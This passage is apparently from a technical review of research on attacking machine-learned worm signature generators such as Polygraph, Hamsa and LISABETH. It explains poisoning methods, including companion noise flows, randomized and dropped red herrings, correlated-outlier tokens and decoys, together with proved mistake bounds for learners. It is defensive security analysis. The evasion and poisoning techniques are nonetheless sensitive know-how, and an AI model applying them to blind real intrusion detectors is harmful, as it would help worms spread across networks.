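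Hamsa's guarantee has the same gap, because it depends on noise resembling normal traffic. If an attacker gives every companion a token that is rare in normal traffic, the limits on false positives no longer restrict how much of the noise the token matches. Perdisci and colleagues did not test Hamsa, so the size of the effect is unknown.

They analysed Nemean only in theory. Nemean groups connections by their mixture of bytes, request type and server response codes. A companion has the same framing as its worm flow and almost the same mixture of bytes, so Nemean would very likely put them in the same group. Since the companion's bytes are shuffled, the group would share little content, and its signature would probably match a lot of normal traffic.

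### Whitelists and counting each byte once

Perdisci and colleagues considered two defences against the attack on the Bayes signature, but they didn't test either of them.

The first defense is a whitelist of moderately common strings, which the generator would use to discard any suspicious flow that contained pieces of them. But the attacker chooses the string, decides how long the pieces are, and can change both during the outbreak, so the defender would have to search for every possible piece of a very large set of strings. That could take a great deal of computation. The filtering might also stop the generator from producing a correct signature that contains one of the pieces. The attack isn't confined to web traffic. In more than 5,000 flows of NetBIOS, a protocol that Windows machines use to share files and other services, the researchers found 87 suitable strings.

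The second defence lets each byte count towards only one token when the Bayes signature adds up scores. In the toy case, "newsletter" contains only two five-letter pieces that don't overlap, "newsl" and "etter", so a request for the newsletter scores 1.4 instead of 4.2. With a threshold of 3.0, the signature again catches every copy of the worm and matches only one normal request in 1,000.

Perdisci and colleagues reply that an attacker could use several strings and cut each into pieces that don't overlap. Three strings like "newsletter" would supply six pieces, and a request containing all three would again score 4.2. But if each string occurs in a tenth of requests, independently of the others, only one request in 1,000 contains all three. The attack would cause many false positives only if the strings usually occurred together, as text added by the same browser might. The researchers accept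 that the false positive rate could be much lower than in their experiments, so this defence looks much more useful than the whitelist. It doesn't protect the conjunction and token-subsequence signatures, because they don't use scores.

### Keeping the companions out

A defence that covers all three kinds of signature has to keep the companions out of the suspicious pool. Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues proposed a simple approach in *LISABETH*, a later generator based on Hamsa. Its dispersion filter passes on only a few flows from each address, so infected machines have to coordinate what they send in order to poison the pool.

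How well this would work against companions depends on how many flows the filter keeps per address. If it kept one, chosen at random, it would separate most worm flows from their companions, and the worm flows could merge with each other again. If it kept two, many pairs would remain. Either limit would affect the attack on the Bayes signature less, because the companions from all the infected machines already contain pieces of the same string.

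Newsome and colleagues reply that a sound initial classifier avoids the attack. TaintCheck, for example, would not label a companion as a worm, because a companion never takes control of the server. Perdisci and colleagues had left such detectors out of their study because they wanted to cover every kind of worm. They considered these detectors largely limited to worms that attack applications, such as Code Red, and ineffective against those that attack the operating system, such as Sasser. They also pointed out that almost all published generators relied on network traffic alone.

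Even so, they too conclude that the solution is to improve the initial classifier. They recommend combining observations from several detectors, on both servers and the network, that consider what a flow does. But a busy site can monitor its servers for only a sample of its traffic, so the generator would have to wait longer to collect enough worm flows.

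## Correctly labelled samples that still mislead the learner

In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues assume that the generator has a perfect initial classifier, so the suspicious pool contains only worm flows, with no companion flows, and the innocuous pool contains only normal ones. The learner can still fail even though every training sample has the correct label, because the attacker writes the worm flows and can choose their contents to mislead it. The paper calls such an attacker delusive.

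Polygraph needed only three worm flows in its tests because its designers filled the free bytes at random, so the flows had little in common except the invariants. A delusive attacker makes the flows share other features as well.

### Red herrings included at random

A red herring is an unnecessary token that the attacker puts in worm flows so that the learner relies on it, and later leaves out. Suppose the toy worm with the invariants GET, XY and QZ has four red herrings, 11, 22, 33 and 44, and includes each of them in a flow with probability 3/4. The generator has captured three flows:

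```
Flow 1   GETa11bXYc22dQZe33
Flow 2   GETf11gXYh22iQZj44
Flow 3   GETk11mXYn22oQZp33q44
```

All three contain GET, XY, QZ, 11 and 22, so the conjunction signature requires all five tokens. The next copy of the worm happens to leave out 11:

```
Flow 4   GETrXYs22tQZu33v44
```

This copy can still infect a machine, but the signature misses it. The signature requires both 11 and 22, and a new copy contains both with probability 3/4 × 3/4, or 56 percent, so the signature misses 44 percent of new copies. Once flow 4 is in the suspicious pool, the generator drops 11 from the signature but keeps 22.

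Testing the signature on normal traffic does not reveal this problem. An extra token cannot make a conjunction signature match more normal flows, so the faulty signature does at least as well on this test as the correct one.

Newsome and colleagues call this the randomized red herring attack. Let α be the number of red herrings and p the probability that a worm flow includes any one of them. A red herring enters the signature if all s captured flows contain it, which happens with probability pˢ. The signature therefore contains α·pˢ red herrings on average, and a new copy of the worm contains all of them with probability p raised to that power. The expected miss rate is

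F(s) = 1 − p^(α·pˢ).

With 400 red herrings, p = 0.995 and 100 captured flows, pˢ is 0.606, so the signature contains about 242 red herrings. A new copy contains all 242 with probability 0.995²⁴², or 0.30. The signature misses about 70 percent of new copies, although the generator learned it from 100 correctly labelled flows. (The formula uses the average number of red herrings instead of the actual number, but an exact calculation also gives 70 percent.)

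The attacker has to choose p with some care. If p is low, few red herrings appear in every captured flow, so few enter the signature. If p is very high, most of them enter it, but new copies rarely lack one. To find the best value, set the derivative of F with respect to p to zero. This gives s·ln p + 1 = 0, so

p = e^(−1/s).

At the best value of p, each red herring has a 37 percent chance (1/e) of appearing in all s captured flows, and the miss rate is 1 − e^(−α/(e·s)). For 100 flows, the best p is 0.990, which raises the miss rate from 70 to 77 percent. A worm needs about 1.9s red herrings to make the signature miss half of all new copies after s captured flows.

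No single value of p is best throughout an outbreak. With 400 red herrings, the formula gives these miss rates:

| Worm flows captured | p = 0.9 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 200 | 0% | 52% | 28% |
| 500 | 0% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 14% |

A low p makes the early signatures useless, but the generator soon recovers. A high p lets more copies get caught at first and keeps the signature imperfect for much longer. (The paper describes 0.999 as the best value for 500 samples, but by its own formula it is the best value for about 1,000.)

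To check the formula, Newsome and colleagues used the ATPhttpd worm from the Polygraph experiments. Its flows contain 800 bytes of padding, which they turned into 400 red herrings of two bytes each. They had Polygraph learn a conjunction signature from s flows and tested the signature on 1,000 new ones. For p = 0.9 and p = 0.995, the measured miss rates agreed with the predictions. The red herrings did not lengthen the worm, because the exploit already needed the padding.

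Newsome and colleagues describe a cruder version of the attack, the coincidental-pattern attack, in the original Polygraph paper. They limited each of about 900 free bytes in the Apache worm to one of two values. Eight such bytes can form only 256 different strings, so if the 900 bytes were contiguous, a typical string would appear in about 97 percent of flows. Many strings therefore occur in all of the first few flows and enter the signature, although later copies of the worm lack some of them. As a result, the conjunction and token-subsequence signatures needed more worm flows to become general enough.

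Polygraph's clustering doesn't help against red herrings. If it puts all the worm flows in one cluster, the signature is the same as without clustering. If it splits them, the signatures miss more new copies of the worm. Suppose the flows in one cluster share the red herrings 11, 22 and 33, and those in another share 22, 33 and 44. A merged cluster would give a signature that requires the invariants plus 22 and 33. The two separate signatures catch a new copy only if it also contains 11 or 44.

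### Red herrings dropped one at a time

In the dropped red herring attack, every worm flow at first contains all the red herring tokens, so the signature requires all of them. The worm then leaves one out, and the signature misses every new copy. When the generator captures a copy without that token, it publishes a signature that no longer requires it, and the worm drops the next token.

If the worm reacts at once and the generator publishes a new signature after every sample, the miss rate is

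F(s) = 100% if s < α, and 0% if s ≥ α.

With 400 red herrings, every signature is useless until the generator has captured 400 worm flows.

This attack is harder to carry out than the randomized one because the worm has to detect when a signature that matches its current copies has come into use. Dropping a red herring before then wastes it, but Newsome and colleagues see little or no disadvantage in dropping one late.

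The defender's delays make the attack more effective, because the worm doesn't reveal its next change until an updated signature is in place. With α red herrings, the worm can therefore spread freely for at least α times as long as the defender needs to generate and distribute one signature. If that took ten seconds, 400 red herrings would give the worm more than an hour, whereas Slammer infected most of its victims in ten minutes.

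Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) later proved, in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, lower bounds on the mistakes that any learner of this kind must make, although a different learner might discard red herrings faster.

### How far the worm spreads in the meantime

To estimate the cost of the delay, Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that probes internet addresses at random. There are N = 2³² addresses and V = 1,000,000 vulnerable hosts, and the generator monitors L = 1,000 addresses. On average, the worm makes N/L probes, about 4.3 million, between one captured sample and the next. Each probe infects a particular vulnerable host with probability F/N, because it has to reach that host's address and get past the current signature. Let U(s) be the number of vulnerable hosts that are still uninfected after s samples, starting from U(0) = V. Then

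U(s) = U(s−1) × (1 − F(s−1)/N)^(N/L).

The last factor is the chance that a given host escapes infection until the next sample arrives. Since N is so large, this factor is almost exactly e^(−F/L). Multiplying these factors for all the samples gives a simple result. The share of vulnerable hosts that the worm eventually infects is

1 − e^(−T/L),

where T is the sum of the miss rates after each sample. In the dropped red herring attack, the miss rate is 1 for 400 samples and 0 afterwards, so T is 400 and the worm infects 1 − e^(−400/1000), or 33 percent, of vulnerable hosts. The same formula gives the other results:

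| Worm | Sum of miss rates, T | Vulnerable hosts infected |
|---|---|---|
| Random free bytes, correct signature after 5 samples | 5 | 0.5% |
| Randomized red herrings, p = 0.9 | 41 | 4% |
| Randomized red herrings, p = 0.995 | 264 | 23% |
| Randomized red herrings, p = 0.999 | 363.5 | 30.5% |
| Dropped red herrings | 400 | 33% |

The paper reports about 4,990 infected hosts without red herrings, 305,000 with the randomized attack at p = 0.999, and 330,000 with the dropped attack. (It prints the first figure as .0499 percent, but 4,990 out of a million is 0.499 percent.) Newsome and colleagues conclude that the conjunction learner does not appear suitable for a distributed defence against worms.

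The worm's speed doesn't appear in the formula, because a worm that probes faster also delivers samples to the generator faster. But because the model measures time in samples, it may overstate how well the randomized attack works in practice. With p = 0.999, even the early signatures block two-thirds of infection attempts. Once they were in place, the worm would spread at no more than a third of its normal speed, so administrators would have more time to patch their machines.

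In most other ways, the model favours the defender. The generator recognises every worm flow that reaches a monitored address, and each new signature takes effect everywhere at once. The worm also wastes probes on hosts it has already infected. A coordinated worm could probe each address only once and leave the addresses most likely to be monitored until last.

If 10,000 addresses were monitored instead of 1,000, the dropped attack would infect only 3.9 percent of vulnerable hosts. The attacker could get back to 33 percent by using 4,000 red herrings, but at two bytes each they would take up 8,000 bytes in every worm flow.

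### Why the Bayes signature resists red herrings

A Bayes signature doesn't require every token to be present, so leaving out a red herring only lowers a worm flow's score. Whether the flow still matches depends on how the generator sets the threshold.

In the earlier toy example, XY scored 1.7 and QZ scored 2.0, and a limit of 0.5 percent false positives led to a threshold of 2.0. Suppose every worm flow also contains four red herrings that score 3 each, bringing its total to 15.7. A generator designed to minimize false positives might set the threshold just below 15.7, which would still match every flow in the suspicious pool. If the attacker then dropped one red herring, the score would fall to 12.7 and the signature would miss the worm. The attacker could repeat this with another red herring after each signature update.

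Polygraph avoids this mistake because it sets its threshold using the false positives in the innocuous pool. The red herrings don't occur in normal traffic, so the threshold stays at 2.0. A worm flow that has dropped all four red herrings still scores 3.7, so the signature catches it. Newsome and colleagues explain that Polygraph's designers chose this rule specifically to prevent the dropped red herring attack.

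Randomized red herrings fail for the same reason. They raise the scores of worm flows by varying amounts without changing the threshold, so they can only make the worm easier to catch.

### Normal requests that outscore the worm

The threshold stays the same only if the extra tokens are absent from normal traffic. In the correlated outlier attack, the attacker uses tokens that do occur in normal traffic, always in the same small group of requests. The attacker wants these requests to score higher than the worm, so that no threshold can separate the two.

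Suppose 5 percent of the requests to a site submit the same form, whose ten field names occur in no other requests. The attacker puts three of the ten names, chosen at random, in each worm flow. Each name then occurs in 30 percent of the suspicious pool but only 5 percent of normal requests, so it scores log(0.30/0.05), or 0.78. A customer who submits the form sends all ten names, which score 7.8 in total. If the worm's invariants occur together in one normal request in 10,000, they score 4 together, and a worm flow scores 4 + 3 × 0.78, or 6.3.

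If the administrator accepts at most 1 percent false positives, Polygraph must set the threshold at 7.8 or higher, and the signature misses every copy of the worm. If the administrator accepts 10 percent, the signature catches the worm but also blocks everyone who submits the form. On a site with a million requests a day, it would block 50,000 of them. Because the attacker chooses which requests to imitate, this blocking amounts to a targeted allergy attack. Newsome and colleagues count either outcome as a success for the attacker.

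The attacker must leave some of the names out of each worm flow. A flow containing all ten would get their full score plus the score of the invariants, so it would always outscore the form.

In general, let α be the number of spurious tokens, β the fraction of them in each worm flow, and q the share of normal flows that contain any given one. Let w be the share of normal flows expected to contain all the worm's invariants, which the paper writes as P(W|−). The attack works if

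q < β and (β/q)^(βα − α) ≤ w.

The condition q < β ensures that the spurious tokens are more common in the suspicious pool than in normal traffic, since Polygraph would otherwise ignore them. The other condition compares the two scores and is easier to read with logarithms:

(1 − β)·α·log(β/q) ≥ log(1/w).

The left side is the score of the spurious tokens that a worm flow leaves out, and the right side is the score of its invariants. With α = 10, β = 0.3 and w = 0.0001, the condition becomes 7 × log(0.3/q) ≥ 4, so q can be at most 8 percent:

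| Share of normal flows with each spurious token | Score of each token | Normal flow with all ten | Worm flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.78 | 7.78 | 6.33 |
| 8% | 0.57 | 5.74 | 5.72 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 4.77 | 5.43 |

The attacker can't see the innocuous pool and has to guess q, but a rough guess is enough. In this example, any value up to 8 percent gives normal flows the higher score. If the invariants occurred together in only one normal flow in a million, the limit would still be about 4 percent. With w at 0.0001, using five spurious tokens would lower the limit to about 2 percent, and using 100 would raise it to about 26 percent. But large sets of tokens that always occur together are hard to find, so Newsome and colleagues consider small values of α the most practical.

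This attack can prevent the learner from generating a correct signature indefinitely, whereas red herrings only delay it. Collecting more worm samples doesn't improve the scores, because each spurious token still occurs in 30 percent of worm flows.

The correlated outlier attack, like the attack with pieces of "newsletter", exploits the assumption that tokens occur independently, but it needs no companion flows. Counting each byte towards only one token wouldn't stop the attack, because the ten field names are separate strings that don't overlap. Newsome and colleagues say it could be adapted for use against Bayesian spam filters.

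They also think it might work on Bayes learners that don't assume independence, depending on the details. This seems harder, because each worm flow in the example contains exactly three of the ten names, so a learner that examined combinations of tokens could learn that a flow with all ten doesn't look like the worm. But such learners need much more training data, which a generator lacks early in an outbreak.

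The evidence is also weaker for the correlated outlier attack than for the randomized red herrings. The limits on q come from the formula, which treats all the spurious tokens as equally common, and the paper reports no test of the attack on recorded traffic. The experiments with companion flows showed that high-scoring normal requests can ruin Polygraph's Bayes signature in practice, but those experiments relied on noise in the suspicious pool.

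### Poisoning either pool

An attacker who can also get fake flows into the suspicious pool has a wider choice of tokens. The fake flows contain all the spurious tokens and none of the invariants, so the spurious tokens become more common in the pool and score higher, while the invariants become less common and score lower.

If the fake flows make up a fraction n of the suspicious pool, each spurious token occurs in a fraction b = n + (1 − n)β of it. Newsome and colleagues show that the two conditions become

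q < b and (1 − n)·(b/q)^(βα − α) ≤ w.

For the same example (α = 10, β = 0.3 and w = 0.0001), these are the highest values of q at which the attack works:

| Fake flows in the suspicious pool | Highest share of normal flows with each spurious token |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 35% |

The worm flows no longer need to contain any spurious tokens. With 50 percent fake flows and β = 0, the limit is about 21 percent, slightly higher than with β = 0.3. The result for 90 percent matters less against Polygraph because its Bayes signatures already failed with that much ordinary noise.

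Newsome and colleagues recommended using month-old traffic for the innocuous pool to stop an attacker from planting the worm's invariants there. An attacker who had just discovered a vulnerability would have to wait a month before releasing the worm, and if the software's makers also knew of the flaw, many machines might be patched by then. They also suggested running monitors on several networks, each with its own innocuous pool, because poisoning all the pools would be much harder.

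Building the innocuous pool from old traffic does not protect against a patient attacker who uses the correlated outlier attack. The spurious tokens don't depend on the vulnerability, so the attacker can choose and plant them in normal traffic before finding a flaw to exploit. When the attacker finds a suitable flaw months later, the tokens are already in the pool.

Newsome and colleagues suggest that the attacker's best strategy may be to use tokens that never occur in real requests. The attacker can then better estimate how common the tokens are in the pool, because only fake flows contain them. But a signature that blocks these tokens harms no customers, so the attacker benefits only if the worm gets through. For that, the attacker must plant enough flows to exceed the administrator's limit on false positives. With a limit of 1 percent and a pool of 100,000 flows, that takes just over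 1,000 flows. The attacker also has to send them while the generator is recording, which is difficult if it samples randomly chosen periods.

### Red herrings against Hamsa

Hamsa guarantees a limit on the share of worm flows that a signature can miss, whatever the attacker puts in the free bytes. Newsome and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not rule out red herrings, because it covers only the worm flows in the suspicious pool and not later copies. In the randomized attack, a signature full of red herrings matches every flow in the pool and so satisfies the guarantee.

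Hamsa will use a red herring if it is rare enough in normal traffic and at least as common in the suspicious pool as the invariants. In the randomized attack with 400 red herrings and p = 0.995, Hamsa's signatures missed 5 percent of new copies after 100 samples, and Polygraph's missed 70 percent. Newsome and colleagues say this is because Hamsa stops adding tokens once the false positive rate is low enough.

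This result probably depends on which parts of Hamsa *Paragraph* tested. A miss rate of 5 percent corresponds to a signature with about ten red herrings, since 0.995¹⁰ is about 0.95. Li and colleagues describe a final stage, which *Paragraph* doesn't mention, that would add back all of the roughly 242 red herrings these 100 worm flows share. The miss rate would then return to about 70 percent. The greedy search seems to resist the attack fairly well, but the complete system may not.

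The dropped red herring attack is also harder to use against Hamsa's search. When several tokens are equally good, the attacker can't predict which one Hamsa will choose, and so doesn't know which red herring to drop. Newsome and colleagues describe a way around this for an attacker who can also inject noise into the suspicious pool. The noise flows contain some red herrings more often than others, so Hamsa will probably choose the most common one first. The attacker drops that one, waits for the new signature, and then drops the next. With n noise flows, the attacker can force Hamsa to repeat its learning up to n times. This version needs mislabelled flows, so a sound initial classifier would prevent it. Cavallaro and colleagues later reported another attack on Hamsa's signature generator and designed LISABETH to withstand it.

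## Repairs to the learner and the proved limits on them

Each of these attacks exploits a step in a particular algorithm, such as Polygraph's clustering or Hamsa's greedy search. A better algorithm might withstand them while still analyzing only bytes. Cavallaro and colleagues found a new attack on Hamsa, then tried to build such an algorithm by repairing Hamsa.

### LISABETH

Their attack makes Hamsa learn a signature that includes none of the worm's distinctive invariants. The attacker puts the same rare decoy tokens in every worm flow, and also sends harmless flows that contain the decoys without the invariants. The decoys then occur in more suspicious flows than the invariants do, so Hamsa's greedy search picks them first. The attacker also sends a few flows that contain only the first decoy, only the first two, and so on, to control the order in which Hamsa picks the decoys.

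Suppose the suspicious pool holds 15 flows. Ten come from the toy worm, and each contains GET, XY, QZ and the decoys 11 and 22. The other five are harmless and contain only GET, 11 and 22. Because the decoys occur in all 15 flows and XY and QZ occur in only ten, Hamsa builds its signature from the decoys, and its final stage can add only GET. Once the worm drops 11, the signature misses every copy.

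Cavallaro and colleagues tried this with 20 decoys. Hamsa produced one signature, made only of decoys, which missed every new copy of the worm. Hamsa also discarded the worm flows it had analysed, so later runs could not correct the mistake.

Infected machines don't need to agree on their decoys, as they do with red herrings. If two machines each send n worm flows and j harmless ones, the invariants occur in 2n flows and each machine's decoys in n + j. The decoys are more common whenever j is larger than n. (The paper says that n must be large compared with j, which seems to be the wrong way round.)

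LISABETH replaces the greedy search with a broader one:

1. Start with every token as a candidate signature, and discard those that match too few suspicious flows.
2. Publish every candidate whose false positive rate is below a fixed limit, and stop extending it.
3. Combine the remaining candidates into signatures with one more token, and keep those that still match enough suspicious flows.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates are left.

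In the toy pool, with the researchers' limit of 1.875 percent, LISABETH publishes QZ, 11 and 22 as three separate signatures. If the worm drops the decoys, the QZ signature still catches it.

The researchers tested LISABETH on polymorphic versions of the Apache, ATPhttpd and Code Red worms, with web traffic from their laboratory as the innocuous pool. In every test, at least one signature per worm contained only invariants. Noise led to some unwanted signatures, but these matched little normal traffic. The average false positive rate was 0.095 percent, or 950 blocked requests a day on a site that receives a million. Enlarging the innocuous pool slowed LISABETH less than it slowed the researchers' own version of Hamsa, so LISABETH could use a larger pool in the same time.

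Cavallaro and colleagues go too far in claiming that LISABETH resists every attack that poisons the suspicious pool, as long as the worm has invariants. LISABETH discards tokens that match too small a share of the suspicious flows, so an attacker who gets enough harmless flows past its dispersion filter could make it discard the invariants.

The search can also become very slow. Suppose the attacker uses 20 decoys that always occur together in 5 percent of normal requests. Every combination of them exceeds the limit on false positives, so LISABETH has to test more than a million combinations without publishing any.

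The repair also helps the allergy attack. LISABETH publishes the decoys as signatures, and the attacker chooses the decoys. If the decoys are pieces of requests for a site's less popular pages, LISABETH will block those pages. The paper doesn't test this, but it follows from the algorithm.

*ERASER*, a University of Texas thesis, proposed another signature generator that uses only content and is meant to resist red herrings and poisoned traffic.

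### When the worm has nothing distinctive to match

All these generators work only if a worm contains features that are rare in normal traffic, at least in combination. *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities* (Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues, 2007) calls this the feature addition assumption and describes a real vulnerability that violates it.

The flaw was in libpng, a widely used library for displaying PNG images. Some PNG images must include a palette, a list of the colours they use. Old versions of libpng skipped a length check if the palette was missing, which let an attacker take over the program. The missing palette therefore distinguishes the worm from normal images of this kind. Polygraph and Hamsa take their tokens only from suspicious flows, so they never consider a token that those flows lack. Apart from Polygraph's Bayes signatures, their signatures can only require tokens to be present.

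The researchers gave the two systems favourable conditions, with no noise and an innocuous pool containing only images. They collected more than 147,000 normal images and generated worm flows that used the flaw in two ways. The median conjunction, token-subsequence and Hamsa signatures each missed every copy of the worm. The best of these signatures missed 82.7 percent of copies, and the best Bayes signature missed 63.11 percent.

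One version of the worm had an invariant, two bytes of an address, but those bytes also occurred in about 63 percent of the normal images because compressed image data looks random. The generators relied instead on the timestamp in each response. The innocuous pool was older than the worm flows and never contained the same timestamps, so they seemed to distinguish the worm perfectly. The resulting signatures worked for at most ten minutes for one version of the worm and one minute for the other. Hamsa's final stage sometimes made this worse by adding timestamps to a signature that had hardly used them.

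Letting signatures require that a token be absent would not be enough. The worm could include the palette's label inside another part of the image, where libpng would not treat it as a palette. A generator can distinguish the two cases only if it accounts for the structure of a PNG file.

In *Catch Me, If You Can*, Van Gundy, Balzarotti and Vigna tested a worm written in PHP, a language for web applications. Such a worm doesn't overwrite an address, so it lacks the most distinctive invariant in the Polygraph experiments. Its code is text, which a program can rewrite in many ways. They exploited a flaw in Limbo, a system for managing websites, and again gave the signature generators only correctly labelled worm flows.

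Without clustering, Polygraph's conjunction signature matched 52.17 percent of normal flows and its token-subsequence signature matched 50.13 percent. Both caught every copy of the worm, but only because they blocked almost every request for "index.php". Nobody had tried to mislead the generator, yet its signatures did about as much harm as an allergy attacker could have hoped for.

With clustering, the two signatures missed 15.93 and 18.18 percent of copies. The first version of the paper gave 82.67 and 91.57 percent, but the researchers corrected the figures after finding that Polygraph had produced inaccurate results. A typical Hamsa signature, learned from 200 samples, consisted mostly of short strings that the samples shared by coincidence, and it missed 91.84 percent of copies.

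### A limit on every learner

These failures concern specific flaws in particular generators. Venkataraman and colleagues instead asked how many mistakes an attacker can force on any current or future generator that learns from byte patterns.

The proofs use the mistake-bound model of learning, which works in rounds. In each round, the attacker presents a flow and the learner predicts whether it is a worm. The learner then receives the correct answer and can change its rule before the next round. The learner is judged by its total number of mistakes.

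The true signature is a fixed conjunction of n invariants. The learner can use any kind of rule, and every label is correct. The attacker knows the learner's algorithm and features, but not necessarily its exact settings.

The attacker's power comes from decoys the learner cannot distinguish from the invariants. For each invariant, Venkataraman and colleagues define a reflecting set, which contains the invariant and every token the learner rates as equally likely to belong to the true signature. If there are n invariants and each set has r tokens, there are rⁿ possible signatures.

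The size of the sets depends on the learner. A learner that checks only whether each token is rare in normal traffic might be unable to distinguish XY from three decoys. If it also checks which pairs of tokens are rare, it might rule out two of the decoys. With two invariants, the number of possible signatures would then fall from 16 to four.

Venkataraman and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least n log r mistakes. (Logarithms are to base 2 from here on.) They obtained their bounds by adapting results from learning theory, and a standard argument of that kind gives the same number:

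1. Take the reflecting set of one invariant and divide it into two halves.
2. Present a flow that contains one half, together with every token from the other reflecting sets.
3. The flow is a worm if the real invariant is in the half it contains. Otherwise it is harmless. Nothing the learner has seen favours either answer.
4. A deterministic learner's prediction is known in advance. Whatever it predicts, half of the remaining tokens would make it wrong, so assume that the real invariant is one of those.
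5. Divide the remaining tokens again and repeat until only one is left. This takes log r rounds, with a mistake in every round.
6. Do the same for the other invariants, which gives n log r mistakes in total.

For example, let the toy worm's distinctive invariants be XY and QZ, with reflecting sets {XY, 11, 22, 33} and {QZ, 44, 55, 66}. There are 16 possible signatures, and the attacker can force 2 × log 4 = 4 mistakes:

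| Round | Tokens from the first set | Tokens from the second set | Prediction | Correct label | Signatures still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | XY, 11 | all four | harmless | worm | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | all four | worm | harmless | 4 |
| 3 | all four | 44, 55 | worm | harmless | 2 |
| 4 | all four | QZ | harmless | worm | 1 |

If the learner had made the opposite prediction in round 1, the real invariant in this argument would have been 22 or 33. A worm's author can't choose the invariants in response to the learner's predictions, because the vulnerability determines them. But the author can divide the decoys at random, so that even the best learner is wrong in half of the rounds on average. This matches the bound Venkataraman and colleagues prove for randomised learners, which make at least ½ n log r mistakes on average.

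The bounds also apply to learners that can produce more complicated signatures, such as regular expressions, because a conjunction is a simple case of these. More accurate labels don't help either, because the bounds hold even when every label is correct.

### The price of avoiding one kind of error

An administrator may insist that a learner never block a normal request, or never miss a worm. Venkataraman and colleagues show that either demand makes the learner much easier to mislead. If the learner may make at most t false positives, where t is less than n, the attacker can force at least (n − t)(r − 1) false negatives. If it may make at most t false negatives, the attacker can force at least r^(n/(t+1)) − 1 false positives.

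Suppose a worm has four invariants and 400 decoys, 100 for each invariant. Then n is 4 and r is 101:

| Learner | Mistakes the attacker can force |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, both kinds of error allowed | about 27 |
| Randomised, both kinds of error allowed | about 13 on average |
| No false positives allowed | 400 false negatives |
| One false positive allowed | 300 false negatives |
| No false negatives allowed | 104,060,400 false positives |
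| One false negative allowed | 10,200 false positives |

The two kinds of error differ so much because a worm flow gives the learner more information than a harmless one. A worm flow must contain every invariant, so the learner knows that any token missing from it is a decoy. From a harmless flow, it learns only that at least one invariant is missing. A learner that must not miss a worm has to block every flow that contains any possible signature, and each harmless flow it blocks may rule out just one of the 104 million possible signatures.

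The dropped red herring attack also causes 400 false negatives against Polygraph's conjunction signatures. In this model, no other learner that must avoid all false positives can guarantee fewer false negatives. A learner can discard decoys faster only if it risks blocking harmless flows.

### How close Winnow comes

Nick Littlestone's Winnow algorithm runs that risk and comes close to the general bound. For this problem, it starts every token at a weight of 1. It adds up the weights of the tokens missing from a flow and classifies the flow as harmless if the total reaches a threshold. It doubles those weights after mistaking a harmless flow for a worm and lowers them after missing a worm.

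An invariant is never missing from a worm flow, so its weight never falls. Every harmless flow lacks at least one invariant, so each false positive doubles the weight of at least one missing invariant. With N tokens and a threshold of N, after log N doublings of an invariant's weight the learner classifies any flow that lacks it as harmless. The learner therefore makes at most about n log N false positives, where n is the number of invariants.

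*The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*, by Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer, limits Winnow's false positives and false negatives together to a constant multiple of k log N, where N is the number of tokens and k is the number that matter. An attacker can force the Perceptron, an older algorithm that adds to its weights instead of multiplying them, to make a number of mistakes proportional to kN.

With k = n and N = nr, Winnow's limit is a multiple of n(log r + log n), the upper bound that Venkataraman and colleagues report. For the worm with 400 decoys, n(log r + log n) is about 35, while the lower bound is about 27. The constant factor could make Winnow's actual limit several times higher, but the number of mistakes still grows only with the logarithm of the number of decoys. Doubling the decoys for each invariant adds one mistake per invariant to the lower bound but doubles the number of misses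 by a learner that allows no false positives.

Even within the proved limits, a generator based on Winnow could greatly reduce the damage from red herrings if the labels were correct. But it would have to block some harmless flows while learning, and an attacker could make those flows resemble customers' requests.

### When the limits weaken

The general bounds assume that the learner must classify every possible flow correctly, including combinations of tokens that no customer would send. Venkataraman and colleagues also consider an easier task, in which the learner must correctly classify only worm flows and normal flows that occur regularly.

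The difficulty of this task depends on the overlap ratio, d, which is the share of the true signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. If a signature has ten tokens and at most five of them occur in the same normal flow, d is 0.5. For learners that add up token weights and compare the total with a threshold, as Winnow does, the attacker can then force at least

log r / log(1/d)

mistakes. For randomised learners, the bound is a quarter of that. With r = 101, it gives these results for deterministic learners:

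| Overlap ratio, d | Mistakes the attacker can force |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | about 7 |
| 0.75 | about 16 |

With four invariants, a value of 0.75 means that three of them occur together in normal traffic. The bound is then within a small factor of the general figure of 27, so the easier task hardly helps. The Apache worm has this problem because at least three of its five invariants occur together in ordinary web requests.

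These figures are minimums, so a low one doesn't prove that any learner will do well. Venkataraman and colleagues say only that generators of this kind may work if the worm's signature overlaps very little with normal traffic and few or no samples are mislabeled. The libpng worm fails the first condition because almost everything it must contain also occurs in normal images.

The bounds also become weaker if the attacker can't find many convincing decoys. Venkataraman and colleagues think suitable decoys probably exist for any learner that relies on traffic statistics, because so much of normal traffic consists of rare content. The decoys don't have to match the invariants exactly, as long as they draw the learner away from the true signature. This is plausible, but the proofs assume that the reflecting sets exist and don't show how large they are in real traffic.

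### Malicious errors in the labels

An older result concerns attackers who can also corrupt the labels. Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied a learner that receives random samples from a fixed source, except that an adversary replaces each one with probability β. The adversary can choose both the content and the label of the replacement. Kearns and Li showed that, in the worst case, no learner can reliably keep its error rate below ε unless

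β < ε / (1 + ε).

The limit arises because two rules may disagree on only a fraction ε of the flows. If a fraction β of the training data is malicious, genuine samples that show which rule is right make up (1 − β)ε of the data. The two rules look equally good if the adversary can add the same number of samples with the opposite label. This happens when β = (1 − β)ε, or β = ε/(1 + ε). To keep errors below 1 percent, a learner can therefore tolerate slightly less than 1 percent malicious samples. The noise injection attack on Polygraph used 50 percent or more, although an attack on a particular learner need not be the worst case.

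Kearns and Li's assumptions differ from those of Venkataraman and colleagues. The worm author can choose all of the samples, not just some of them, but cannot attach false labels as Kearns and Li's adversary can. Kearns and Li also measure the error rate on future random samples, while the 2008 bounds count mistakes made during learning. Neither result therefore implies the other. Collecting more samples doesn't remove Kearns and Li's limit, whereas the learner in the 2008 model can eventually find the true signature.

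Blum, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, notes in earlier work that when all the labels are correct, any algorithm for the mistake-bound model can be converted into one that learns from random samples.

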